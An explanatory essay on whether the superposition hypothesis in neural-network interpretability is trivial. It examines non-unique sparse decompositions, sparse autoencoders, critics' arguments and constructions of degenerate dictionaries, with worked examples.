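# Is the superposition hypothesis trivial? Non-unique sparse decompositions and the conditions for uniqueness

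## What superposition claims and what a sparse decomposition is

The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer of an artificial neural network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the layer's space, and this works because only a few features are active on any one input. Since 2022, a good deal of work in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, has built on this idea. One of the field's main tools, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the numbers inside a network as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. The triviality objection is that such a rewriting is always available, whatever produced the numbers, so finding one is no evidence for the hypothesis.

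### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input (in a language model, each word or piece of a word in its context), a layer produces a list of n numbers, called the activation vector x, where n is the layer's width. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two small language models, with widths of 512 and 1,024. Researchers run the network over a body of text to collect N such vectors. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used 8 billion of them, from a layer of width 512.

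Each activation vector x is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector of length one in that space. A network represents a feature linearly if the feature's presence adds a multiple of one fixed direction to x, where the multiple is the feature's strength. When several features are active, their contributions add. The usual example is word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Only the map from strengths to x has to be linear, so a feature's strength can be any function of the raw input, however nonlinear.

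When feature directions are at right angles to each other, the dot product of x with one of them gives that feature's strength, and the other features contribute nothing. But a layer of width n has room for only n such directions. Suppose a weighted sum of mutually orthogonal directions equals zero. Taking the dot product with any one direction removes every other term, so that direction's weight must be zero. The directions are therefore linearly independent, and an n-dimensional space holds at most n linearly independent vectors. Any direction beyond the first n overlaps with at least one of the others.

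The overlap can be small, though. Among m unit directions in n dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))) in absolute value, a classical bound that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the size that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, the bound is about 0.04. The largest cosine in a learned set will usually be higher, but having eight times as many directions as dimensions doesn't force any two of them to be close.

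### The hypothesis, and why it is more than polysemanticity

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) put the hypothesis in the form that later work uses. The hypothesis is that a network learns more feature directions than it has dimensions, all of them almost orthogonal, because the extra features lower its error by more than the overlaps between them raise it.

Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. The dot product of an activation vector with one feature's direction is that feature's strength plus, for every other active feature, its strength times the cosine between the two directions. If only a few features are active, the unwanted sum has only a few small terms, and a later nonlinear step can set small leftovers to zero. If hundreds are active at once, the terms add up, so the hypothesis depends on features being sparse.

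Shi and colleagues give an example with two features and a layer that has a single dimension. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and they switch on independently with probability p. Let x be the value of feature A minus the value of feature B, and read A as the positive part of x and B as the positive part of −x. This readout fails only when both features are on, since x is then 0, the same as when both are off. If p is 0.01, that happens on one input in ten thousand. A purely linear readout does much worse, since it never accounts for more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

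The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and wrote with one in mind, that features are roughly the properties that would have their own neurons in a sufficiently large network. They also trained small networks on artificial data with known features and saw superposition form. Either way, the hypothesis is about what a network represents, which makes it a stronger claim than any statement about the shape of a cloud of points.

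Superposition is also a stronger claim than the observation that prompted it, which is that neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A neuron here is a coordinate of x that passes through its own nonlinear function, as each coordinate does in many layers. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity. Superposition would explain it, since more than n features can't each have their own neuron when there are only n neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition.

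The simplest example of neurons responding to several features without superposition is a rotation. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both features by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but there are still two features in two dimensions, their directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers everything. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition, from earlier work by Prieto and colleagues, that does not depend on neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy. The superposition hypothesis in its usual sense also requires more such features than dimensions.

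Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons that neither rotation nor superposition explains. They forced models to be so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next word, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in just one context, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three words elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss. Polysemantic neurons on their own are therefore fairly weak evidence for superposition, and better evidence requires looking for the directions themselves.

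### Dictionaries, codes and sparse autoencoders

In a toy network the experimenter can read the feature directions off the weights. In a trained language model nobody knows them in advance, and the usual approach is to estimate them from the activation vectors. The working model is

x = Dz + e.

Here D is the dictionary, a table with n rows and m columns. Each column is one direction, called an atom. The code z is a list of m coefficients, one for each atom, and e is the error, whatever the atoms leave out. The dictionary is overcomplete if m is greater than n. The support of a code is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients, and a code is k-sparse if its support has at most k atoms. All N activation vectors share the one dictionary, while each has its own code. (Papers in this field swap the letters freely: Elhage and colleagues write n for the number of features and m for the number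 of dimensions.)

A sparse decomposition is interesting only when k is far below n. Almost any dictionary contains n linearly independent atoms, which span the space, so it can represent every activation vector exactly with at most n nonzero coefficients.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary and a rule for finding codes together. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and replaces negative results with zero, which gives the code z; SAE researchers call its entries latents. The decoder multiplies z by D and returns a reconstruction x̂. (Most versions also subtract a fixed offset from x at the start and add it back at the end.) Training runs through the activation vectors in batches and adjusts both parts by gradient descent to lower the loss

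‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|z₁| + … + |zₘ|).

The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction, the sum of coefficient sizes penalises codes with many or large coefficients, and the researcher sets the balance between them with λ. The atoms have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues note, training could shrink the penalty by making the atoms longer, because doubling an atom and halving its coefficient leaves x̂ unchanged.

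The researcher also sets m. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on the same layer, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of OpenAI's large language model GPT-4. These numbers are the sizes of the fitted dictionaries, not counts of the features in the network.

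An SAE's encoder computes a sparse code with one matrix multiplication, then sets negative values to zero. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, but good approximate solvers exist and are stronger than this encoder. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker encoder partly because they worried that a powerful solver might find structure that the network itself can't read, whereas an SAE does roughly what a layer of the network could do. Their worry is sensible, and it implies that the activations might contain structure the network doesn't use.

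The sparsity term in the loss is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, L1, which stands in for the number of nonzero coefficients, L0. L0 stays constant under small changes to the coefficients and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. L1 changes smoothly enough to train on and often leads to codes with many exact zeros. But the two measures can rank codes differently. A code with one coefficient of 3 has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 3, while a code with three coefficients of 0.5 has an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 1.5.

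L1 also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Suppose x is exactly a times one atom, with a positive. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the best code understates a even though the atom matches the direction of x exactly. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for dropping the L1 term. Their encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 directly, and their loss is the squared error alone.

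Researchers judge reconstruction by comparing its error with the error from always guessing the average activation vector. Gao and colleagues divide the first error by the second, and one minus that ratio is the variance explained. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for reconstruction no better than the average. SAE results typically give the variance explained (or the error) at a given L0. These two measures show how well a dictionary compresses the activations, but not whether its atoms are the directions the network uses.

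### One point, many codes

With three atoms in a plane (n = 2, m = 3), a point can have more than one exact code. Suppose the atoms are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2. The point (1,1) is the sum of the first two atoms, which gives it the code (1, 1, 0). It is also √2 times the third atom, which gives it the code (0, 0, √2).

The point (1,1) has other codes too. Adding t to the diagonal atom's coefficient and subtracting t/√2 from each of the other coefficients leaves the point unchanged, so the codes of (1,1) form a line. The table lists some codes of (1,1) and (2,1), with their L0 and L1.

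| Point | Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1,1) | (0, 0, √2) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1,1) | (½, ½, √2/2) | 3 | 1.71 |
| (2,1) | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| (2,1) | (1, 0, √2) | 2 | 2.41 |
| (2,1) | (0, −1, 2√2) | 2 | 3.83 |

For (1,1), L0 and L1 both select the diagonal atom, but the sparsest code may not be the right one. Suppose the atom (1,0) stands for "red", (0,1) for "triangle" and the diagonal for "red triangle". A network that represents colour and shape separately puts a red triangle at (1,1) by adding two features. A network with a dedicated red-triangle feature can put it at the same point with one. Because the activation vector is identical, choosing the sparsest code gives "red triangle" in both cases. Shi and colleagues describe the same preference in real SAEs, where one latent for a conjunction incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents for its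 parts.

Counting nonzero coefficients does not single out one code for (2,1), since three different codes use two atoms each. Minimizing the L1 norm gives (1, 0, √2), but that selection is due to the penalty.

The general case works the same way. If the atoms span the space, the equation x = Dz puts n conditions on m unknowns. Adding any list of coefficients that D sends to zero to one code of x gives another code of x. Those lists form a space of dimension m − n, so the exact codes of each point form a family of the same dimension. With 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, each activation vector has a 3,584-dimensional family of exact codes. Bricken and colleagues describe the task as inverting "a very rectangular matrix", which is possible only because the code is supposed to be sparse. This count assumes a fixed dictionary, whereas an SAE has to find the dictionary too.

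A trained SAE returns a single code for each x because its encoder is a function. The training loss determines which code it returns, but the loss above has no term for how the network produced x or what later layers do with it. A better score therefore doesn't show that the code reflects the network's computation. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its atoms densely over the space, and would be of no interest. Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They said they were agnostic, though they took the reappearance of similar features in separately trained models as a sign of something real.

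The triviality objection is that for any collection of activation vectors, one can choose a set of directions, more numerous than the dimensions, so that every vector is a sparse combination of them, whether or not the network uses those directions. Finding such a decomposition would therefore not be evidence that the network holds features in superposition.

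## The objection as its proponents argue it

People who raise the triviality objection make at least three different charges, and an answer to one can leave the other two untouched.

- Charge A (existence): any set of activation vectors has some sparse decomposition over an overcomplete dictionary, so finding one is no evidence of superposition.
- Charge B (non-uniqueness): the same vectors have many decompositions that are equally sparse and equally accurate, and nothing in the vectors selects one.
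- Charge C (irrelevance): even if only one decomposition fits, its atoms may describe the data passing through the network and not the variables the network computes with.

None of these objections implies that superposition is false. A and B limit what we can conclude from a sparse decomposition, and C can hold even in a network with a lot of superposition. A theorem proving that the decomposition is unique would refute B but not C. However, B implies part of C. If two different dictionaries fit equally well, at most one of them can be the list of variables that the network computes with, and we can't tell which from the vectors.

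### Charge A: some decomposition always exists

SAEs explain most of the variance in activations, and StefanHex, in *StefanHex's Shortform*, raised the objection by asking whether that alone is evidence that activations are sums of a few sparse features. To test this, StefanHex tried k-means clustering, which picks a set of centres and replaces each activation vector with the nearest one, so each code has a single active latent and features never add. Clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones.

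StefanHex describes this as a weekend experiment and counts it as evidence neither for nor against SAEs, which seems right. It weakens one argument for superposition, because a method that never sums features performs nearly as well. But language model activations may well form clusters for reasons specific to them, so the method's success on them is weak evidence about charge A, which concerns arbitrary data.

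The charge is certainly true at two extremes. If any number of atoms can be active, perfect reconstruction is trivial because, as Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the layer's own neurons already provide it. If the dictionary can be any size, one atom per data point also gives perfect reconstruction. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic encountered both problems in practice, reporting on their Transformer Circuits Thread that low reconstruction error for a classifier required either about as many features as examples or many active features on each example.

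Between the extremes, charge A is much less obvious. If a fixed dictionary has m atoms and each code can use at most k of them, with k below n, then the vectors that have an exact code lie in a finite number of k-dimensional subspaces of the n-dimensional space. These subspaces have no volume, so a vector drawn at random from a smooth distribution falls in none of them. Charge A holds in this range only if the dictionary is large relative to the number of vectors or the critic tolerates a fair amount of error. A small, sparse and accurate decomposition would be informative about the activations, though it would not yet show that the network uses its atoms.

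### Charge B: nothing selects one

*Methodological disaster zone*, a post on Christopher Potts's Stanford blog, states charge B directly. It says that even zero reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity don't determine an SAE's features, which makes it hard to say what the "true" features would be. Under some conditions, the data would identify the dictionary up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms, but according to the post, these conditions are unlikely to hold in real settings.

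This goes further than the observation that a point in the plane has several codes over three known atoms, because here the atoms themselves can change. The charge succeeds only if two dictionaries fit the same vectors with the same sparsity and error, and differ by more than order, sign and scale. If a theorem's conditions for uniqueness are merely sufficient, a dictionary can be unique without meeting them. So the claim that these conditions fail in real settings, if correct, removes a guarantee of uniqueness but doesn't show that rival dictionaries exist.

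Charge B also assumes that a right answer exists. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, examined this assumption in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). On the weak reading of linear representation, some or many of the features a network uses have their own directions, while on the strong reading all or nearly all do. Smith considers the weak reading well supported and the strong one speculative, since finding many linear features doesn't show that there is nothing else.

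There is a complete true dictionary for an SAE to find only if the strong reading holds. If only the weak reading holds, part of each activation vector has some other structure, and an SAE will still use atoms to represent that part because its loss penalizes reconstruction error. The question of which of two dictionaries represents that part correctly may have no answer, in which case Charge B would apply to only some atoms.

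In the comments, Smith argued that stronger forms of the hypothesis imply a set of ground-truth features, and that a wide enough or well-tuned enough SAE should converge on them, perhaps with a visible jump as researchers vary its settings. Smith knew of no evidence for such convergence, even in toy models. Convergence would count against charge B in practice, although SAEs trained with the same loss might also agree because that loss favors some decompositions over others. Smith considered it a virtue of the strong form that evidence can count against it, whereas a vague feature hypothesis is hard to disprove. Charge B also can't be disproved if "feature" means only "an atom that some SAE found", because there is then no true dictionary and the charge holds by definition.

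### Charge C: the animal-drawing network

The fullest argument for charge C comes from a debate on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, about the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability. One commenter called superposition "basically not real and a confused concept" and complained first that SAEs provide the wrong kind of simplicity. The commenter argued that a good summary of a layer would use a fixed set of fewer than n variables, whereas an SAE uses more than n, most of them zero at any moment.

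The commenter also noted that engineers can often replace a weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, which acts on fewer directions, and lose little. This is surprising if the network needs more dimensions than it has. A second commenter thought low-rank approximation works because of superposition. Its success is weak evidence either way, since a small set of directions could carry a few dense variables or many sparse ones.

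The second commenter then offered a more concrete argument. If an SAE has 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and people can interpret half of them, then there are eight times as many interpretable directions as dimensions. The commenter thought this looked like clear evidence of superposition and asked what else could explain it.

The first commenter answered with a thought experiment about a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process the request and output fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers using purely geometric procedures, none of which handles "giraffe" as such.

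Suppose someone trains an SAE on the activations of the drawing half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal, and more than the layer has dimensions. The commenter guesses that its latents would be "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, and that a larger dictionary would add "fat giraffe". If a researcher then sets the fifty numbers by hand to values that suit a unicorn, the network draws one, even if its training data had no unicorns and its first half could never produce those values. A compressed catalogue of animals, which the researcher might have inferred from the latents, couldn't do that.

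If the guess about the SAE is right, the example shows that the argument from counting fails. Finding eight times as many interpretable latents as dimensions shows superposition only if the network uses each of those latents as a variable. In the drawing network, an SAE could find thousands of interpretable latents, even though the layer has only fifty variables and can represent them without superposition. The count is still some evidence, but how much depends on how often networks without superposition would produce the same count, and nobody in the debate had a figure for that rate.

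The commenter expected such cases because good summary variables can vary independently, as temperature and volume do in a gas. A network might describe images with one variable for how tree-like something is and another for its size. An SAE trained on those two dimensions could return "bush" (moderately tree-like, small), "fir" (very tree-like, large) and "house" (not tree-like, large), and with more atoms it could separate two species of bush. The commenter argued that sparse variables share a lot of information, so a network would do better to compress them into a few dense ones.

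That last step doesn't follow, because sparsity alone doesn't show that a layer uses a few dense variables. A thousand features that switch on independently, each on 1% of inputs, are sparse but share no information. They are still compressible, because each carries only about 0.08 bits, or about 81 bits in total. But a network can exploit this by giving the features overlapping directions, which is superposition. The argument works better for sparse features that are regions of a smaller space, as the animals are regions in the space of furriness, size and tails.

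The situation described in the example would also be detectable from the activations. If fifty variables enter the layer linearly and the layer carries nothing else, all its activation vectors lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace after subtracting the average. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds orthogonal directions in order of how much variance lies along each, would find no variance beyond the fiftieth direction. This would show that the layer needs only fifty numbers, though it wouldn't identify furriness or size. A layer whose activations spread over all its dimensions requires a more complicated explanation.

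### The reply from many tasks

Another commenter accepted the point about the drawing network but denied that language models resemble it. On every input, the drawing network does one thing, which fifty numbers are enough to describe. A language model does a huge number of things, roughly one at a time, and would need one set of variables for drawing an animal, another for Latin grammar and another for completing a line of code.

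A layer with separate coordinates for every variable of every task would be enormous, and it would use most of its capacity to represent combinations that never occur, such as a particular animal height together with a particular Latin verb mood. So the network reuses its coordinates across tasks. Because each task is rare, its variables are sparse across the whole body of text, even though within the task they can be as dense and freely combinable as furriness and size.

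The reply also explains why an SAE might find the right variables. The sparsity penalty favours a separate latent for every kind of animal, but a dictionary of limited size has to cover all the other tasks too. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks with fifty variables each. Covering the variables takes at most 100,000 atoms (two per variable, since SAE coefficients can't be negative). Covering 1,000 special cases in each task takes a million atoms. A dictionary of 131,072 atoms, the largest that Bricken and colleagues trained, would have room for the variables but not for the special cases.

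With the same numbers, the 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues used would have room for both, and the sparsity penalty would favour the special cases again. The defence therefore works for dictionaries large enough to hold the network's variables but too small to list their combinations. Researchers don't know how many tasks a model performs, so they don't know what that range of sizes is.

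Two other things would have to be true. First, tasks have to be numerous and rarely active. The commenter cited counting arguments, intuitions about text, and the fact that models can retrieve obscure facts irrelevant to nearly every input. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't measure how many tasks there are or how often they are active. Second, different tasks have to use different directions. If the Latin task and the drawing task use the same fifty directions, and later layers tell them apart by context, those directions have several meanings but the layer has no more directions than before. That would be polysemanticity without superposition in the sense of Elhage and colleagues.

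Another participant's version of the worry was that SAEs pick up structure in the underlying data rather than structure the network has learned. This participant expected the two mostly to coincide, because a model predicts text better if it learns the correlations in that text. SAE training also somewhat favours atoms that combine. For example, if the data has clusters centred at w, x, y, z and y + z, and the SAE has only two atoms, it does best to learn y and z, because together they also reconstruct the fifth cluster. The participant added that SAEs trained on a small language model with random weights looked bad, although Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings such SAEs score about as well as those from trained models.

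If the many-tasks reply is right, language models have superposition across tasks. But a "giraffe" latent could still stand for a combination of dense variables within one task, so the reply doesn't establish that any particular latent is one of the network's variables. It is therefore stronger as a defence of the superposition hypothesis than as an answer to charge C.

### Features of the activations or of the model

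*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, generalises charge C to methods that examine one layer's activations in isolation. It argues that such methods tend to find features of the activations, which help to explain the activations' statistics, while researchers want features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

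A commenter on the post gave a simple case in which the data fall on a complicated curve in a plane and a layer only rotates the plane. A sparse dictionary will divide the rotated curve into several distinct features. But the layer rotates every point in the same way, so none of those features plays a role in what the layer does.

The post's main argument concerns features that combine, such as colours and shapes. An SAE trained on one layer can't show whether the model uses the combinations or their parts, because the model need not use the sparsest code. One of the post's writers conceded in the comments that SAEs don't always choose combinations. Suppose two families of features each have k active. If every active pair, one from each family, has its own feature, k² features are active, compared with 2k if the families stay separate. When k is above 2, the separate features are sparser,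 so a well-tuned SAE should learn those. The model might still use the pairs, perhaps because they suit a later computation.

The concession may give SAEs too much credit. The count of k² assumes that every active pair fires, which reconstruction doesn't require. If a₁ and a₂ are active in one family and b₁ and b₂ in the other, all equally strong, their sum a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ equals (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂), which needs two pair atoms instead of four separate ones. It also equals (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁), so even with the pair dictionary fixed there are two equally sparse codes. A limited dictionary would still push an SAE towards separate features, because there are many more pairs than parts.

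Some commenters didn't think this was a problem. If an SAE reports "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", researchers can add up the effects of the two latents to recover the effect of "red". One commenter thought the distinction didn't matter, because a model computes in its own terms and the researcher's job is to translate them. The post's defenders replied that the same argument applies to the raw neurons, which represent the activations perfectly. Researchers could in principle work everything out from those too. They added that if researchers have to look at later computation to find the right features, the activations alone aren't enough to identify them.

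How much this matters depends on the purpose. A researcher can use a "giraffe" latent to find out whether a layer carries information about giraffes without understanding how the drawing works. But the latents don't let the researcher predict what the network will draw when the fifty numbers take new values, since none in the catalogue stands for a unicorn. The post's writers said they put "may be" in the title because they had no knockdown argument.

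Smith adds another way for charge C to be true. A network might use a direction for something like a loop counter, which has a definite role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input. The right atom exists in this case, but people who judge latents by the texts that activate them could discard it as meaningless. A network might also have abilities that no direction represents. When a chess program selects a move after a deep search, the reasons for the choice are spread over the whole search, and there may be no single place that holds them. A dictionary would then leave out part of the computation, however well it reconstructs the activations.

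### Superposition as the default expectation

A different sense of "trivial" came up in a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a post about the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment. The commenter defended mechanistic interpretability and listed strong evidence for interesting features in superposition among its achievements. But the commenter conceded charge C from the start by leaving open whether a network's own mechanisms use the features in that form.

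Another commenter thought the evidence supported only two looser claims, that neurons don't each do a single thing and that the residual stream (the vector to which a transformer's layers add their outputs in turn) represents more things than it has dimensions. The commenter argued that people would have predicted both without looking inside a model, and that the fact that transformers work is enough to rule out one thing per dimension. The commenter saw no strong evidence for any very specific claim about large models.

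The default-expectation argument is easy to confuse with charge A. Charge A is that a sparse decomposition would turn up whether or not the network had superposition, so finding one shouldn't change anyone's mind. The default-expectation argument is that something like superposition is probably true, so confirming it shouldn't surprise anyone. A critic can hold both views, but only charge A is about the strength of the evidence.

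The argument depends heavily on what counts as a "thing". If any yes-or-no property readable from an activation vector counts, two dimensions are enough for any number of things, because every straight line across a plane divides its points into two groups. Nearly any representation would then hold more things than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is more specific, since it is about sparse features with their own directions, which a working transformer need not have.

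The first commenter mostly agreed, and separated the claim that features are sparse from the claim that they outnumber dimensions. This commenter now said the evidence was for sparsity. Inferring superposition from sparsity takes a further argument, that a network trained for long enough on a complex problem would waste capacity if it didn't let sparse features share dimensions. The commenter found that argument persuasive, with caveats, but was far from certain that superposition exists in any truly "atomic" decomposition of a network's computation.

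The evidence for sparsity was that people find SAE directions easier to interpret than PCA directions. The sceptic granted this for individual directions but objected to the comparison, because PCA doesn't split a layer into as many parts and each SAE feature accounts for only a tiny fraction of what the model does. The sceptic added that both methods score roughly zero when measured by how much of the model's performance human-written explanations can recover. The first commenter accepted that point, and also that people may simply find rarely active features easier to describe, but still thought the success of sparsity was informative.

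Interpretable latents are probably evidence of structure beyond what charge A predicts, because the charge guarantees some sparse decomposition but not one whose atoms correspond to things people recognise. The comparison can't show which difference between the methods makes SAE latents more interpretable. PCA is limited to n directions, makes them orthogonal and doesn't encourage sparsity, and an SAE differs in all three respects. Better interpretability also doesn't answer charge C. In the animal-drawing network, PCA would return mixtures of furriness, size and tail length, while an SAE would return "giraffe". People would rate the SAE's directions as much easier to interpret, even though the network would still be drawing from its fifty numbers.

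## Dictionaries that make any activations sparse

We can check charge A, that some sparse decomposition always exists, by building one for arbitrary vectors and counting its atoms. A dictionary is degenerate if it makes data sparse by construction, whatever produced the data. Degenerate dictionaries are easy to build, so charge A is true as it stands. But they need a huge number of atoms, many active atoms per vector, or data that takes only a few distinct values. If the data spreads evenly over all directions, no dictionary of the size researchers usually train can represent it both very sparsely and accurately, and a short calculation gives the best possible score.

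### One atom for every data point

Any N activation vectors, even pure noise, have a sparse decomposition in a dictionary of m = N atoms, which are the vectors themselves scaled to length one. Each vector equals its length times its own atom, so every code has a single nonzero coefficient and the error is zero.

An SAE can represent this solution exactly. Gao and colleagues scale every activation vector to length one before encoding it. If each latent is the dot product of the input with one atom, the latent for the input's own atom is 1 and all others are smaller, so an encoder that keeps only the largest latent selects the right atom. Gao and colleagues start training with the encoder and decoder matched in this way, and they note that an infinitely wide SAE would be optimal before training.

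This dictionary would need 8 billion atoms for the 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues collected. It would also represent new vectors poorly unless they resembled the old ones. Suppose the 8 billion vectors were isotropic, meaning spread evenly over all directions of the 512-dimensional space. The atom closest to a new vector drawn in the same way would explain only about 8% of that vector's squared length.

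One can therefore expose this construction by scoring the dictionary on vectors left out of its training, and by training on far more vectors than there are atoms. SAE researchers generally do the latter. Bricken and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on about 61,000 vectors per atom.

### Covering the directions block by block

Another construction works on every vector, including unseen ones. We split the n coordinates into blocks of b coordinates each. For each block, we choose enough unit vectors as atoms that any direction in the block is close to one of them. To code a vector, we take its part in each block, find the atom closest to it in direction, and use their dot product as the coefficient. Each block contributes one active atom, so k = n/b.

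If the closest atom in a block is at an angle θ to the vector's part in that block, the reconstruction loses a fraction sin²θ of that part's squared length. So if every direction in each block is within θ of one of that block's atoms, the reconstruction loses at most sin²θ of the whole vector's squared length. This holds for every vector, so it requires no assumption about the data.

Take n = 768 and b = 2, which gives 384 blocks, each of them a plane. Put 16 evenly spaced directions in each plane. This makes 6,144 atoms, eight times as many as there are dimensions. Neighbouring directions are 22.5° apart, so no vector's part is more than 11.25° from an atom, and the loss is at most 3.8%. On isotropic data every angle up to 11.25° is equally likely. With δ = π/16 (11.25° in radians), the average loss is

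½ − sin(2δ)/(4δ) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3% of the variance. None of the coefficients is negative, so the decoder of an SAE could use this code. An eightfold overcomplete dictionary thus explains 98.7% of the variance of noise.

However, k is 384, half the number of dimensions, which is not very sparse. At this level, the dictionary hardly needs to be specially chosen. With only the coordinate axes as atoms, keeping the 384 coordinates of each vector that are largest in absolute value and setting the rest to zero explains about 93% of the variance of isotropic Gaussian data. The same method with k = 32 explains about 25%.

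To bring k down to 32, the block construction needs blocks of 24 coordinates, and the number of atoms needed to cover a block grows exponentially with its size. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, use a covering result by Wyner. It implies that about D^(−b/2) atoms are enough to approximate any vector in b dimensions with a loss of at most a fraction D of its squared length. The table applies this formula with n = 768 and D = 0.2, so that the dictionary explains 80% of the variance. The formula holds in the limit of large b, so the rows for small blocks are rough.

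| Block size b | Active atoms k | Atoms per block | Atoms in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 625 | 60,000 |
| 12 | 64 | 15,625 | 1 million |
| 16 | 48 | 390,625 | 19 million |
| 24 | 32 | 244 million | 7.8 billion |

At k = 32, the block dictionary needs about as many atoms as Bricken and colleagues had activation vectors. A dictionary that stored each of those vectors as an atom would be no larger and would reconstruct them exactly.

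Jeong and Kim use one set of atoms for the whole space. Their method approximates a vector with its best single atom, subtracts that approximation, and repeats the process on the remainder with the same set. If the set is fine enough that the best atom always leaves at most a share D of the squared length, the error after k steps is at most Dᵏ. To reach 20% error in 32 steps, D can be about 95%, which by the formula above takes about 244 million atoms in 768 dimensions. This is 1/32 as many as the block dictionary needs, because all 32 steps share the same atoms.

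Their general theorem is that if the number of atoms grows exponentially with n, however small the exponent, some dictionary makes every signal sparse as n grows. This is probably the cleanest formal version of charge A. But the theorem requires exponential growth, and 244 million atoms is about 10,000 times as many as the 24,576 in a dictionary with 32 atoms per dimension.

Jeong and Kim also distinguish representing a signal from recovering the code that produced it. In the representation problem, they write, "there is no *true* representation", and a good dictionary should offer several similarly accurate codes for the same signal. This connects charge A to charge B. A dictionary that can closely approximate every possible vector can often do so with several different codes for the same vector, so its success at compressing the data makes its codes less informative.

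### Nine atoms where six would do

The constructions so far ignore the data's structure. Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes a case where a dictionary tracks real structure and still gets the units wrong. Suppose a layer represents coloured shapes, with one direction for each of three colours (red, blue, green) and each of three shapes (circle, triangle, square). Assume that the layer has six dimensions, that the six directions are at right angles to each other, and that every input shows one colour and one shape, both at strength 1. The vector for a red triangle is then "red" plus "triangle".

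A dictionary of six atoms reconstructs every input exactly using two atoms at a time, and a dictionary of nine atoms, one for each coloured shape, does so using only one. The single atom's coefficient is √2, as it was for the red triangle in the plane earlier.

| Dictionary | Atoms | L0 | L1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coloured shapes | 9 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

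The nine-atom dictionary scores better than the six-atom one on both measures of sparsity. Switching from six atoms to nine lowers the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty by 0.59λ on every input. The advantage is even larger for an SAE that keeps only the largest latent (k = 1), because the six-atom dictionary then loses half of each vector's squared length. With k = 2 the advantage disappears, because both dictionaries reach zero error and so have the same loss if the loss is squared error alone.

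The layer in the example has no superposition, since its six features lie at right angles in six dimensions. A researcher who counted interpretable atoms would wrongly conclude that it has nine features, the same kind of mistake as in the animal-drawing network.

The overcount grows quickly with the number of properties. With five properties of ten values each, a dictionary of 50 atoms uses five atoms per activation, while a dictionary of 100,000 atoms, one for each combination of values, uses only one. The larger dictionary lowers the L1 norm from 5 to √5, about 2.2. Smith compares it to the number system of Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name.

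The nine-atom dictionary is the one-atom-per-point dictionary applied to data with only nine distinct points. Unlike the dictionary that memorises noise, it passes a test on new inputs, because a new red triangle is identical to the old ones. But it depends on the data being this regular. If the training data had no blue triangles, a dictionary of the other eight combinations couldn't reconstruct one without negative coefficients, whereas the colour and shape atoms could. If red sometimes appears without a shape, no combination of the nine atoms can reconstruct it exactly, since each atom contains equal amounts of colour and shape.

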